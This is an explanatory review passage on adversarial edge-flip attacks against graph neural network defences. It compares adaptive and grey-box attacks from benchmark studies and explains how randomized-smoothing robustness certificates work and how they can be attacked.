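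The adaptive attacks were designed around how each defence worked. Against a filter such as Jaccard-GCN's, an attacker can restrict the search to edges that the filter will keep. When a defence contained a step without useful gradients, the researchers removed the step or replaced it with a smoother one during the search, then tested the resulting edge flips on the complete defence.

SVD-GCN needed the second method. Its low-rank approximation makes gradients unstable and discards most false edges, so Nettack wastes its budget. The researchers approximated the defence's effect as

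LRA(A + δA) ≈ LRA(A) + δA × weight

where LRA is the low-rank approximation, δA holds the attacker's changes, and each weight shows how well a change fits the graph's main patterns. The search could then choose edges that the defence would keep. It took three days of work to get a first version running, compared with about half an hour for Jaccard-GCN. SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML fell below 24% under global attacks that flipped only 2% of the edges.

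Mujkanovic and colleagues summarised each global attack in one number, the area between the curve of accuracy against budget and the accuracy of a network that ignores edges. They measured this area only up to the budget where the two met, because beyond that point discarding the graph is the better defence. For targeted attacks they used the whole area under the curve. Averaged over evasion and poisoning, these robustness scores were 40% lower under adaptive attacks than under non-adaptive ones, which doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 40 points.

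Almost half the defences did worse than the undefended GCN under the strongest global attacks, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and the Soft Median network kept some advantage in some settings. Deletions were unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and the Soft Median network. That makes sense for GNNGuard, which looks for suspicious edges among those present and can't replace missing ones.

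Mujkanovic and colleagues blame a common design method, in which researchers find a property that separates false edges from real ones, often by studying a single attack such as Nettack, and build a filter around it. The attacker then avoids edges with that property. *GPromptShield* (2026) gives the same diagnosis and describes a detector trained on many artificially attacked edges so that it can recognise unusual edges without relying on a hand-picked property. The detector still learns from particular attacks, and an adaptive attacker can include its score in the search.

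### How much a grey-box attacker could adapt

Ngo and colleagues leave out attacks designed to circumvent a particular defence because they want to study a practical setting in which neither side knows the other's model or strategy. This is a reasonable choice for estimating the danger from an uninformed attacker, and Mujkanovic and colleagues agree that such attacks matter for security. GNNGuard's 5% result therefore applies to attackers who don't expect GNNGuard.

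The benchmark includes one adaptive comparison. Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD directly against two defended models, ElasticGNN and RobustGCN, and compared the results with those of edge flips found on the usual GCN surrogate. They describe the differences as marginal. On average over the three citation networks and five budgets, the adaptive attack fooled ElasticGNN on 34.4% of targets, and the surrogate flips fooled it on 34.6%. For RobustGCN the rates were 48.0% and 49.7%.

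The largest differences are on Cora, and they go in the wrong direction:

| Flips against RobustGCN on Cora | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD with a GCN surrogate | 32.4% | 58.0% | 62.0% | 64.7% | 64.9% |
| PR-BCD against RobustGCN itself | 27.7% | 49.3% | 56.1% | 60.5% | 62.9% |

(One caption in the benchmark swaps the two labels, but the figures match its other tables only in this order.)

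An attacker with full access should never do worse than one with only a surrogate, so the search against RobustGCN probably went wrong. The small gap is therefore weak evidence that knowledge of a defence doesn't help. The two defences are also poor test cases because they offered little protection. With one flip, the fixed attacks fooled RobustGCN on an average of 26.7% of targets, almost as many as for an undefended GCN. The benchmark didn't run the adaptive version on GNNGuard, whose error rates are low enough that an adaptive attack would have far more room to raise them.

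A grey-box attacker can also adapt to a defence without seeing the victim's weights. The Jaccard filter depends only on node features, which the attacker has, so the attacker can avoid linking dissimilar nodes with one extra line of code. For GNNGuard, the attacker can train a surrogate that includes GNNGuard and use it to choose which edges to flip. Both approaches require guessing the type of defence, but the code for the well-known ones is public.

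The results of Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest that such guesses could work reasonably well. They tried the flips designed for each model on the other models. The flips designed for the model itself were the strongest attack in 15 of 16 cases, but for many defences the flips from some other model also worked well, especially those designed for ProGNN. They published their attacked graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that loses its advantage on any of these graphs isn't robust in the worst case. Passing the test is much weaker evidence of robustness, since SVD-GCN would partly pass if the graphs designed to attack it were left out.

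### What a certificate guarantees

A robustness certificate holds regardless of what the attacker knows. It guarantees that no set of edge flips within a stated budget will change the model's prediction, so it covers adaptive attacks and attacks that nobody has invented yet.

A defender can add randomness to prove that a prediction cannot change. The defender runs the model thousands of times, deleting each edge with probability 0.9 before each run, and predicts the class the model outputs most often. Let P_A be the share of runs that output this class and P_B the share that output the runner-up.

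Now suppose the attacker adds k edges. With probability 0.9^k, the random deletion removes all of them, and the model sees the same kind of graph as it would have seen without an attack. In the worst case, every other run goes to the runner-up. The leading class still wins if

0.9^k × (P_A − P_B) > 1 − 0.9^k

Certifying a prediction against one added edge therefore requires a lead of more than 0.11. Three added edges require more than 0.37, and five require more than 0.69. For seven or more edges, the required lead is greater than 1, so this method can't certify any prediction. The defender estimates the shares from a sample of runs, so the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. Published certificates use more refined calculations and also cover deletions.

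The protection removes nine in ten real edges along with the false ones, which moves the model's clean accuracy towards that of a network without edges. A certificate also doesn't show that a prediction is correct. A model that ignores the graph gets a certificate for every prediction at every budget, including the wrong ones.

*EvA* showed that an attacker can target certificates. Its evolutionary search needs no gradient, so it can look for edge flips that reduce the number of predictions the defender can certify. Each certificate still holds for the graph on which the defender computed it, but the attacker may have changed that graph first. The defender may then be unable to certify many predictions that are still correct, and may certify some that the attacker has already made wrong.
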